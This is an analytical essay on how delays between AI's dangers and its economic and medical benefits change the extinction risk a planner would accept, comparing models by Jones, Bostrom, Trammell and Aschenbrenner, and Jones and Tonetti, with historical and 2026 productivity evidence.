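But their account of why growth accelerates casts doubt on a long lag if AI takes over. If slow human decisions delay the gains, an AI that takes over those decisions also removes much of the delay, so the lag L between the danger and the boom would be short. Jones likewise expects existential risk to be greatest in the scenarios where AI raises living standards most. This objection is weaker if the danger is a person using AI to make a virus, because that requires no takeover and doesn't speed up the economy. It is also weaker if factories and power stations are a bottleneck, a possibility that Growiec and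 Prettner set aside by assuming that energy and hardware will be plentiful.

Gan's model covers a much shorter period. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe within eighteen months is 75%. The gains are the services that AI companies sell to their customers. These begin in the first month, and Gan adds up their value over either two years or five. Under one policy that puts safety research first, customers lose 13% of that value over five years, but all of it over two. Gan does not convert services into an acceptable risk of extinction, so the model gives no cutoff to compare with the others.

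### Assumptions behind the cutoffs

In the lag model, growth jumps from 2% to 10% in a single year, but some gains would probably come earlier. If AI added one percentage point to growth throughout the twenty-year wait, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 2.8% instead of 2.3%. Growiec and Prettner also mention a possible "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or falls while firms reorganise around a new technology. If growth dropped to 1% during the wait, the cutoff would be 1.6%. In both cases, a one-point change in growth during the wait moves the cutoff about as much as shifting the boom by several years.

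The model also simplifies by putting the whole risk on the first day. If the same total probability were spread over the twenty years before the gains, the cutoff at γ = 2 would lie between 2.3% and 3.2%. A greater difficulty is that AI may involve a series of gambles. harsimony asks what would happen to a society that applied such a cutoff at several turning points. Accepting a 2.3% risk five times gives a total chance of extinction of about 11%. That is reasonable only if each gamble brings a new gain as large as the one in the model. If all five are steps towards the same boom, their combined risk has to stay within 2.3%.

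If extinction is twice as bad as the sum of the individual deaths the planner counts, every cutoff in the tables should be halved, so the lag still changes the cutoffs by the same proportion.

harsimony tried building this extra aversion into Jones's model. In these versions AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and the planner becomes cautious about gambling with the size of the population. The acceptable risk is 52% if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% under a more cautious formula. The 36% is hard to defend. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today count for nothing at the start.

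## The case for hurrying despite the delay

The cutoffs for a delayed boom count only extra consumption, but the best argument for hurrying is about preventing deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and the effects of age, and an AI that could cure those conditions would save more people the sooner it arrived. Even if cures took twenty years to follow from a capability, reaching the capability a year earlier would still bring the cures forward by a year. That could spare up to 62 million people who would otherwise die about two decades from now, rather than today's patients.

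### Why longer lives count for so much

Jones describes lower mortality as being "in the same units" as extinction risk. In his simple model, a person's chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the yearly extinction hazard and m is the ordinary death rate, so only their sum matters. If AI adds an extinction hazard of 0.5% a year and better medicine cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each person is as likely to die in a given year as before. Unlike extra consumption, an extra year of life keeps its value as people approach the utility ceiling. For someone near the ceiling, it is worth almost the full 7 units.

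Jones's richer model starts with a death rate of 1% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. If AI halves that rate, r falls from 2% to 1.5%. At γ = 2 and with 10% growth, welfare with AI becomes

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

compared with 325 without AI. The risk cutoff is 29%, up from 4.9%. At γ = 3 it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 26%.

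Jones assumes that both gains begin on the day of adoption. The lagged cutoffs below are original calculations that use his equations but keep mortality at 1% a year and consumption growth at 2% a year until year L.

| Utility curvature γ | No lag | 20-year lag on both gains | 40-year lag on both gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| 2 | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 26% | 19% | 13% |

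A twenty-year delay removes 55% of the consumption gain at γ = 2 but only 33% of the gain from longer lives, because people don't value extra years of life less as they get richer.

At γ = 2, the planner now accepts both of the AI researchers' median risk estimates, 5% and 10%. The planner would refuse a 10% risk only if the lag reached about 61 years. With a twenty-year lag and 10% growth afterwards, medical gains from AI would have to lower the death rate by only 22% to justify a 10% risk, and by 8% to justify a 5% risk.

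These results depend on the birth rate. Jones holds it constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster, and the planner counts everyone in it. If births fell by as much as deaths, the population would follow the same path as without AI, and the cutoff at γ = 2 would return to 4.9%. The cutoff is therefore 29% only if the planner values a larger population or cares specifically about the people already alive. The second kind of planner ignores births and discounts at 1% a year on top of mortality, which leads to the same equations and the same 29%.

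Jones also tries a much lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. For a singularity at γ = 2, this reduces the cutoff from 7% to 3% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality. A twenty-year lag would lower the 91% only to 90%. Jones argues that the faster population growth is not essential, and gives an example in which the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount would accept a 50% risk, which is well below 91% but still an enormous gamble.

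### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to potentially fatal surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

On average, Bostrom assumes, people have 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

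(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold is 98.6%. It is much lower if medicine turns out to be harder than Bostrom expects. An extra 20 years of life instead of an extra 1,360 would justify a risk of 33%.

Like Jones's cutoffs, the 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom agrees that this is the wrong comparison if safety research during a delay can reduce the risk, and most of his paper is about how long to wait.

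### How long the patient should wait

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But people in Bostrom's model have 40 years left to live on average, so 2.5% of them die each year. Each of them had an 80% chance of a much longer life, so the wait deprives about 2% of people of that longer life. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of about 19%, and at this rate of safety progress the planner launches as soon as the risk falls to that level.

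An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, waiting achieves so little that the planner launches at once. At 10% a year the best wait is 9.4 years, but at 90% it is 1.7 years, because by then research has removed most of the risk.

Bostrom then adds three complications: a 3% discount rate, a better quality of life after launch, and aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. The table below shows his results for safety progress of 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

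| Model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With risk aversion | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

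Discounting delays the launch if superintelligence only makes lives longer, because most of the added years are centuries away and count for little, while a failed launch destroys years that are close and count for a lot. If life also becomes better, part of the benefit starts immediately after launch, and an impatient person does not want to postpone it. If life improves enough, discounting therefore brings the launch forward. When the initial risk is 50% and life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from zero to 3% shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7. By Bostrom's formula, life has to become about 23% better for discounting to start bringing the launch forward at the rate of safety progress in this example. If safety improves by only 1% a year, life has to become about 3.4 times as good.

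Even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching at every level of risk. In that case, the formula gives a risk threshold of (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + s), where m₀ is the death rate before launch, ρ is the discount rate and s is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With the numbers above, the threshold is 34%. If the risk is higher, a short wait is worthwhile because the improved chance of reaching the better life outweighs the losses from deaths and discounting during the wait.

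Most people are risk-averse about their own lives and would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Bostrom bases the degree of risk aversion he assumes on studies of how people value extra years of life, and it lengthens the waits only modestly. Without discounting, it would lower the 97% threshold to about 93%. If the risk starts at 50% or 80% and safety improves by 10% a year, the risk-averse planner still launches when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%.

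Bostrom's figures overstate the harm of a short wait. He assumes that people die at a constant 2.5% a year because that rate gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day out of 8 billion people is under 0.8% a year. Most deaths come in old age, so fewer people die in the next few years than he assumes, and more die later. If the actual death rate replaces his in the first row of the table, the best wait for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about ten years. The 97% threshold does not change, because it depends only on how long people live on average.

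### If the cures come years after the launch

In Bostrom's model, the death rate falls on the day a superintelligence is launched. A superintelligence might design treatments quickly, but somebody would still have to test, manufacture and deliver them. The thresholds below are original calculations that use Bostrom's equations but assume that the death rate and quality of life stay unchanged for L years after a successful launch.

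| Assumptions | No lag | 20-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 1.5% discounting | 61% | 41% | 24% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 21% | 8% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | 46% | 22% |

Without discounting, the lag hardly matters. In the model, 61% of today's population is still alive after twenty years, and the 1,400 extra years that each of them gains easily outweigh the 40 years that everyone would have had anyway.

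With 3% discounting, 1,400 years of life have a present value of only about 33 years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people would otherwise have had. That gain is small enough for a lag to destroy most of it. The thresholds fall so quickly because Bostrom's 3% comes on top of a 2.5% death rate, making the effective discount rate 5.5%, nearly three times the 2% in Jones's model. Someone who discounts at 3% and expects AI's medical benefits to take 40 years would refuse a 10% risk if AI only lengthened life.

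The lag also weakens the argument that impatience favours speed. If the initial risk is 50%, safety improves by 10% a year and life becomes twice as good twenty years after launch, the best wait is 9.3 years without discounting, 10.9 years at a 3% discount rate and 13.1 years at 5%. Discounting becomes a reason to wait again because the better life no longer starts at launch.

Even with the lag, the planner launches immediately if the risk is low enough. In the same example with 3% discounting, the threshold is 16%, which is above both of the researchers' median estimates. If AI lengthens life without improving it, the threshold falls to 7%, and the planner would wait about three years if the risk started at 10%.

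Bostrom suggests that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the very ill and people whose lives are hard have most to gain from speed. He rejects the view that extra life has little value after about seventy, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But if treatments arrive twenty years after launch, most of these patients will die too soon to benefit. An 85-year-old would gain almost nothing from a launch either this year or in five years, yet would still face the risk on launch day.

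### A fast approach and a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help with their work, and then to slow as the easy improvements run out. In one of his examples, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years.

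Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system were ready today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. If it were ten years away, many of Bostrom's planners would want to speed up its development. In one such case, where the risk starts at 20% and safety research in the meantime lowers it by 5% a year, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

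This plan depends on someone being able and willing to pause when the time comes. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer more attractive than one imposed by government, because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is a few months ahead, which might be enough for the 3.6-month pause but probably not for the 1.3-year one. Governments could extend the pause, though Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. Development might move to military projects or to less careful countries. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards, or a temporary halt might become permanent.

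The model also places all the risk on launch day. If the finished system can already do serious harm from inside the laboratory, the pause before launch is dangerous too, and building the system sooner brings that danger forward.

### Danger before medicine

Bostrom, too, expects danger to come before the benefits, and uses this as a reason to hurry. Systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of thinking, could spread the ability to make biological weapons, control swarms of drones or increase the chance of a major war. They could also help discover medicines, but those would have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. So Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. If they do rise, a long pause would prolong the dangerous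 period.

Bostrom tests this by doubling the death rate once AGI is available. In the example with the 1.3-year pause, a planner facing an initial risk of 20% now pauses for about seven months. At an initial risk of 80%, the pause falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 years. Conversely, if ordinary medicine cut deaths to the level he hopes superintelligence would achieve, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, because fewer people would die during the wait.

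This argument holds only if the launch ends the dangerous period. A superintelligence might quickly detect attacks or negotiate an end to a war, but protection against engineered viruses would also need sensors, vaccines and factories. If those take years, people would remain exposed after the launch. Bostrom expects the benefits of near-AGI systems to arrive late because trials and distribution take time. The same delays would apply to superintelligence unless it could shorten them.

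A higher death rate is still a reason to hurry when the gains are delayed, but a weaker one. Suppose safety improves by 10% a year, the discount rate is 3% and life is twice as good once the gains arrive. If they arrive on launch day, doubling the death rate raises the highest risk at which the planner should launch from 25% to 35%. If they arrive twenty years after launch, and the higher death rate lasts until then, doubling the death rate raises that risk from 16% to 20%.

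### Whose survival matters

Commenters on the online version of Bostrom's paper mainly discussed his decision to count only existing people. One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the stance correct on its own and offers it as one component of a more complex view. Another reader defended the stance as close to how people behave, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

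A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Ordinary deaths during the delay don't threaten that survival, so the only reason to hurry is the chance that another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity before AI can help prevent it. If that chance is 0.1% a year, about the present level in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, and AI safety improves by 10% a year, the planner should launch only when the risk from AI itself has fallen below 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's model. The two calculations count different losses from waiting but choose the date by the same principle, which Gan traces to both Bostrom and a 2021 model by Damon Binder.

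### Shortening the dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes humanity more or less likely to survive in the long run. They make a case for speed that does not depend on saving existing people.

Their starting model contains only state hazard. The hazard at any moment depends on the level of technology, A, and humanity passes through every level in turn. The total hazard over all time is

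∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where δ(A) is the yearly hazard at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through that level. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the hazard that builds up there. A jump forward can make next year more dangerous than this year and still improve humanity's long-run chances, because people would have had to pass through the dangerous levels anyway. Stopping is the worst policy. If the hazard stays above zero for ever, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

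But speed helps only if technology eventually makes humanity safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, the total hazard over time is infinite and humanity does not survive at the old speed. A temporary acceleration would not change that outcome.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer future because safety is a luxury. When people are poor, they accept dangerous technology for the sake of extra consumption. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. A similar curve describes pollution in countries that grow rich. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. High curvature therefore makes growth lead to safety in this model, whereas in Jones's it makes people unwilling to gamble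 for growth.

In their worked example, γ is 1.5, the present hazard is 0.1% a year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology removes ten years of hazard and raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. This supports acceleration, but the gain is small. If the leap itself carried a one-time extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, humanity would be safer without it. A leap through AI with a 5% extinction risk would therefore leave humanity much less safe, unless the present hazard is several times higher than they assume or AI removes far more than ten years of hazard.

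### Whether a safe period follows

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the safe period will come. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who believe humanity faces very high risks should place less value on efforts to reduce them, because if every century is dangerous, surviving this one only exposes humanity to the dangers of the next. The usual reply is that the danger is temporary, but Thorstad finds little support for this claim. An online *Summary* of the paper reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, a willingness to consume less would not necessarily make anyone safer.

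Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids this criticism because it has more advanced technology directly raise the hazard. People can reduce that hazard by giving up some of the consumption the technology makes possible, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The model explains why rich people would want to spend money on safety, but it still assumes that the spending works well enough. It requires that a richer society could bring the hazard below its old level by keeping consumption at its old level and spending all the rest on safety. If it could not, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. The model also assumes that a single planner makes the choice, whereas AI companies and governments compete with each other.

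### When speed itself adds danger

The case for acceleration is stronger for state hazard than for step hazard. Step hazard does not fall when experiments come sooner, and it can rise when more of them happen at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by letting the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. At ζ = 1, doubling the number of experiments a year doubles the yearly risk but halves the time they take, so the total risk stays the same. At ζ = 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. A race between AI companies could raise the total in this way if it left less time to learn from one model before training the next.

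When both kinds of hazard exist, the safest speed balances them. According to the December 2025 abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and possibly high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter that quotes that version, treats the paper as a general argument against slowing down. But a positive speed can be slower than the present one. Suppose existing dangers carry a hazard of 0.1% a year, new experiments add 1% a year at today's pace, and ζ is 2. The safest speed is then about a third of today's. If the two hazards were swapped, it would be about three times today's.

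The argument for speed also requires progress in safety to accelerate along with progress in dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed timetable. Humanity then has some chance of surviving if dangerous technology advances slowly, but none if it advances fast enough to outpace the protection. AI could cause this kind of acceleration if it made viruses quicker to design but vaccine factories no quicker to build.

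A benefit lag creates the same imbalance between danger and wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model uses one variable, A, for both the level of dangerous technology and the most that people could consume, so a new capability makes society richer as soon as it appears. If the boom comes twenty years later, so does most of the extra willingness to pay for safety. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario where the hazard rises with consumption, the boom would increase the danger when it came. Despite the lag, a planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model who expects a richer future would still spend more on safety straight away, because there is more to protect. But until the boom arrives, people have to pay for that safety out of their present incomes.

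## How slowly the gains arrive

At γ = 2, a five-year lag in benefits lowers the risk cutoff from 4.9% to 4.0%, while a forty-year lag lowers it to 1.0%. Nobody can observe the lag for AI yet, so estimates rest mainly on the history of earlier technologies and on models that project that history forward.

### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and that their share did not pass half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew by roughly 5% a year during the 1920s. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the end of the transition to electric power to the 1940s.

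Factory owners had good reasons to be slow in switching to electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so builders stacked the floors close to the engine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, even though the old one was still usable.

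The forty-year lag looks shorter if we measure it from a later date. David found that electrification sped up only after 1914–17, when electricity prices fell, and productivity began growing quickly within a few years. So for much of the lag, electricity itself was still becoming cheaper and easier to get. For a comparison with catastrophe, however, we have to measure the lag from when the danger begins. If an AI model can help someone attack a bank but is too unreliable to help run one, the years that engineers spend making it reliable are part of L.

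Computers took about 25 years to lift productivity growth. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3% a year for the next decade, after which growth slowed again. If AI brought a boom of that size on the same timetable, it would justify a risk of only about 0.3% at γ = 2.

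Some of the early gains from a new technology may not appear in the statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm then assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output drops to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the five are building something valuable. When they finish, the 100 workers produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16% from its low point, which exaggerates the 10% improvement over the original output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting this kind of hidden investment in computers and software would have put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

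Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI has failed. But Jones's planner values consumption, and the J-curve does not shorten the lag before consumption rises. The firm's customers get 95 units while the five people are redesigning it.

AI could also be valuable even if it never raises growth above 2%. In his May 2026 slides, Jones suggests that electricity, engines and the internet may have kept American growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next such invention. Suppose growth would fall to 1% without AI and stay at 2% with it. At γ = 2, that difference alone would justify a risk of 2.6%, slightly more than a boom to 10% growth starting in twenty years would justify.

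### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measure how much automation has contributed to American growth and use the result to project the effects of AI. In their weak-link model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. Because the costs are equal at that point, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do.

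This gives a simple equation for the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from using more labour or capital:

productivity growth = baseline + s_K × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. The share of income that goes to capital is s_K. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly

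1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Almost all the growth came from machines improving faster than people did, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. In the computer industry the difference was at least 9.5 points.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving at the same pace at the tasks they already did. The tasks left to people would have limited how much those improvements raised productivity.

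The weakest part of this accounting is the measure of automation. No statistical agency records which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and complex mathematics are easier for machines than walking or handling objects.

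### Two futures from the same model

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research. New ideas improve machines, machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Whether this loop eventually makes growth explode depends on a number they call Φ, which is approximately

Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly improvement in people's productivity, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity of substitution and g is the initial growth rate of total output. Jones and Tonetti set h to 0.5%, σ to 0.3 and g to 3%. If automation continues at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, Φ is just below 1. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry, at about 4% a year, Φ is about 2.

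If Φ is above 1, each turn of the loop has a larger effect than the last, and income becomes infinite in a finite time. If Φ is below 1, the growth rate rises towards a limit. In the historical case this limit is high, at 19% a year, but the economy approaches it extremely slowly.

| March 2026 draft | AI continues past automation | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
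| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with a steady 2% trend | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 |

Income can become infinite only if people automate every essential task, or if the share left to humans shrinks towards zero. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth in both futures eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the historical case, this limit makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

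Jones and Tonetti have changed their figures between drafts and have also lowered σ. Markus' Academy, summarising a February talk, reported a 75-year delay before explosive growth and about two centuries before infinite income. Jones's May slides show a faster version of the computer-industry future, with growth of 13% in 2040 instead of nearly 10%. The slides do not date the explosion, but if growth keeps accelerating in the same pattern, the explosion comes around 2053, compared with about 2057 for the March figures.

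The singularity version of Jones's calculation can be adjusted for these dates. If consumption grows at the ordinary 2% for 34 years and becomes infinite in 2060, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 1.9%, compared with 7.1% for an immediate singularity.

But the benefit lag can be much shorter than the time until the explosion, because growth can rise well before then. In the March draft's fast future, growth is 4.2% at the start of the simulation and passes 6% within ten years. If growth followed that path from today, the cutoff would be about 3.9%, and more than half of the gain would come before the explosion. In the slow future, growth rises so gradually that the cutoff is only around half a percent. Growth in the fast future therefore accelerates almost at once, and that future would support a long lag only if the acceleration started later.

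### How the lag could be a few years

The strongest reason to expect a short lag is that AI could remove the scarcity of workers. Businesses can order more machines but not more people. If AI can do everything a worker does, a company that buys more computers and robots also gets more workers, and some of those workers can build the next batch or do research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and concluded that growth of around 30% a year is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

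Replacing workers would not be enough by itself. When machines do every task, the economy grows at the rate at which people add to the stock of machines:

growth = (share of output invested) × (output per unit of capital) − depreciation

With the figures Jones and Tonetti use, this is 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3% a year. For growth to reach 30%, machines would have to produce more than four times as much per dollar of capital, unless people invested far more. If they invested 60% of output, a 46% increase in output per dollar of capital would be enough. Consumption would halve at first, but with 30% growth it would recover in just over two years.

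AI research could supply the improvement in machines. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) model how progress in one kind of research speeds up others. Better AI software could help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips could run more AI researchers. AI might also improve physical work before robots can do it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe an early stage in which AI tells people with ordinary manual skills how to do work that now takes years of training.

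Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the possibility of aiming research at a bottleneck, because each new idea in the model improves machines at every task in the same proportion. In practice, the reward for improving a bottleneck grows as other things become cheap. If AI made half of the economy's inputs free, a 1% improvement in the remaining half would raise output by 1%, twice as much as before.

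Coey also questions whether ideas would keep getting harder to find as quickly as Jones and Tonetti assume. In their model, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate of ideas from the same research effort to an eighth. An AI that can search and combine earlier work might weaken this effect. Coey suggests extending the model to include digital workers whose numbers grow with investment in AI, and to let machines make people better at the tasks they still do. Coey doesn't offer a rival forecast, and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

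Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for someone with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be in areas such as energy, and the historical pace of automation would be a poor guide. The data on that pace end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they reflect little of the recent progress in AI.

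In *AI in 2040*, a discussion from the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Edelman project growth of 10% by 2035 and joke that AI people will think that absurdly low. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress. People who agree that very capable AI is close can therefore still expect very different lags before the economic gains arrive.

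Robots would also take time to build. Suppose the first million general-purpose robots exist in 2030 and the number doubles every year. Robots would then match the 160 million or so people who work in the United States in just over seven years. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted 9% more industrial robots in the world at the end of 2024 than a year earlier, a rate at which the number doubles about every eight years. If economic growth jumped to 10% in 2037, the lag from today would be about eleven years, and the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 3.2%.

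Past forecasts about single jobs are a reason for caution. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. These examples count most against forecasts in which AI masters one task at a time. A robot that could learn almost any job would avoid much of this delay, though someone would still have to show that it was safe around patients and traffic.

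A lag of around ten years seems possible, but only if general-purpose robots arrive soon and factories increase their number much faster than the number of robots is growing now. A lag of two or three years would require AI to transform physical production almost immediately, as well as automate research.

### What the 2026 figures can show

American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the average since the Second World War, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Newsroom America had reported overall growth of 1.4% for the second quarter.

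The yearly figure is good evidence that the United States is not yet on Jones and Tonetti's fast path, where growth should already be well above 4%. Output per hour differs from income per person, but not by enough to hide an acceleration of that size.

A small effect would be much harder to see. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of what AI might add to yearly productivity growth over the next decade: less than 0.1 percentage points (Acemoglu 2024) and 0.7 points (Aghion and Bunel 2024). Productivity growth rose by 2.2 points between the second and third quarters of 2026, about three times the higher estimate. The third-quarter release gave no cause for the rise, so it would be wrong to credit it to AI. A weak quarter wouldn't show that AI contributes nothing, either. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in data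 on employment, output or productivity.

Surveys of businesses give earlier information, but only about adoption. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI recently, and the share answering yes rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. Later in 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to roughly 17%. Both versions count a company where one person uses a chatbot to draft letters the same as one that has rebuilt its operations. A rising share therefore shows that more firms are trying AI, but not how far they have got with the kind of reorganisation that made electric motors profitable.

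The effects of weak links are easier to see in software, because programmers adopted AI early and their output leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step towards a product people use. Someone must also decide what to build, check that it works and persuade customers to try it.

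The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of how much further releases could rise. Suppose that coding is 2.8 times as productive, releases are 1.3 times as high and nothing else about making software has changed. At σ = 0.5, coding must account for about 36% of the cost of a release, and unlimited free coding would raise releases to 56% above their original level. At σ = 0.2, it would raise them to only 31% above that level, so almost all of the gain would already have arrived.

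These calculations assume that the other steps don't improve, but AI may also learn to test software and talk to customers, which would raise both ceilings. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of value, because one excellent program can be worth more than a thousand that nobody uses. Demirer and colleagues found that a large jump in one task can produce a much smaller rise in finished products, but their findings don't establish how long the gap will last or whether it would be similar in hospitals and factories.

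### Gains that growth figures miss or record late

Some benefits of AI have already arrived without appearing in GDP. When someone gets free medical advice or language help from a chatbot, there is no sale for statisticians to count. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that American users would want $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month. For about 82 million users, that comes to $97 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of GDP.

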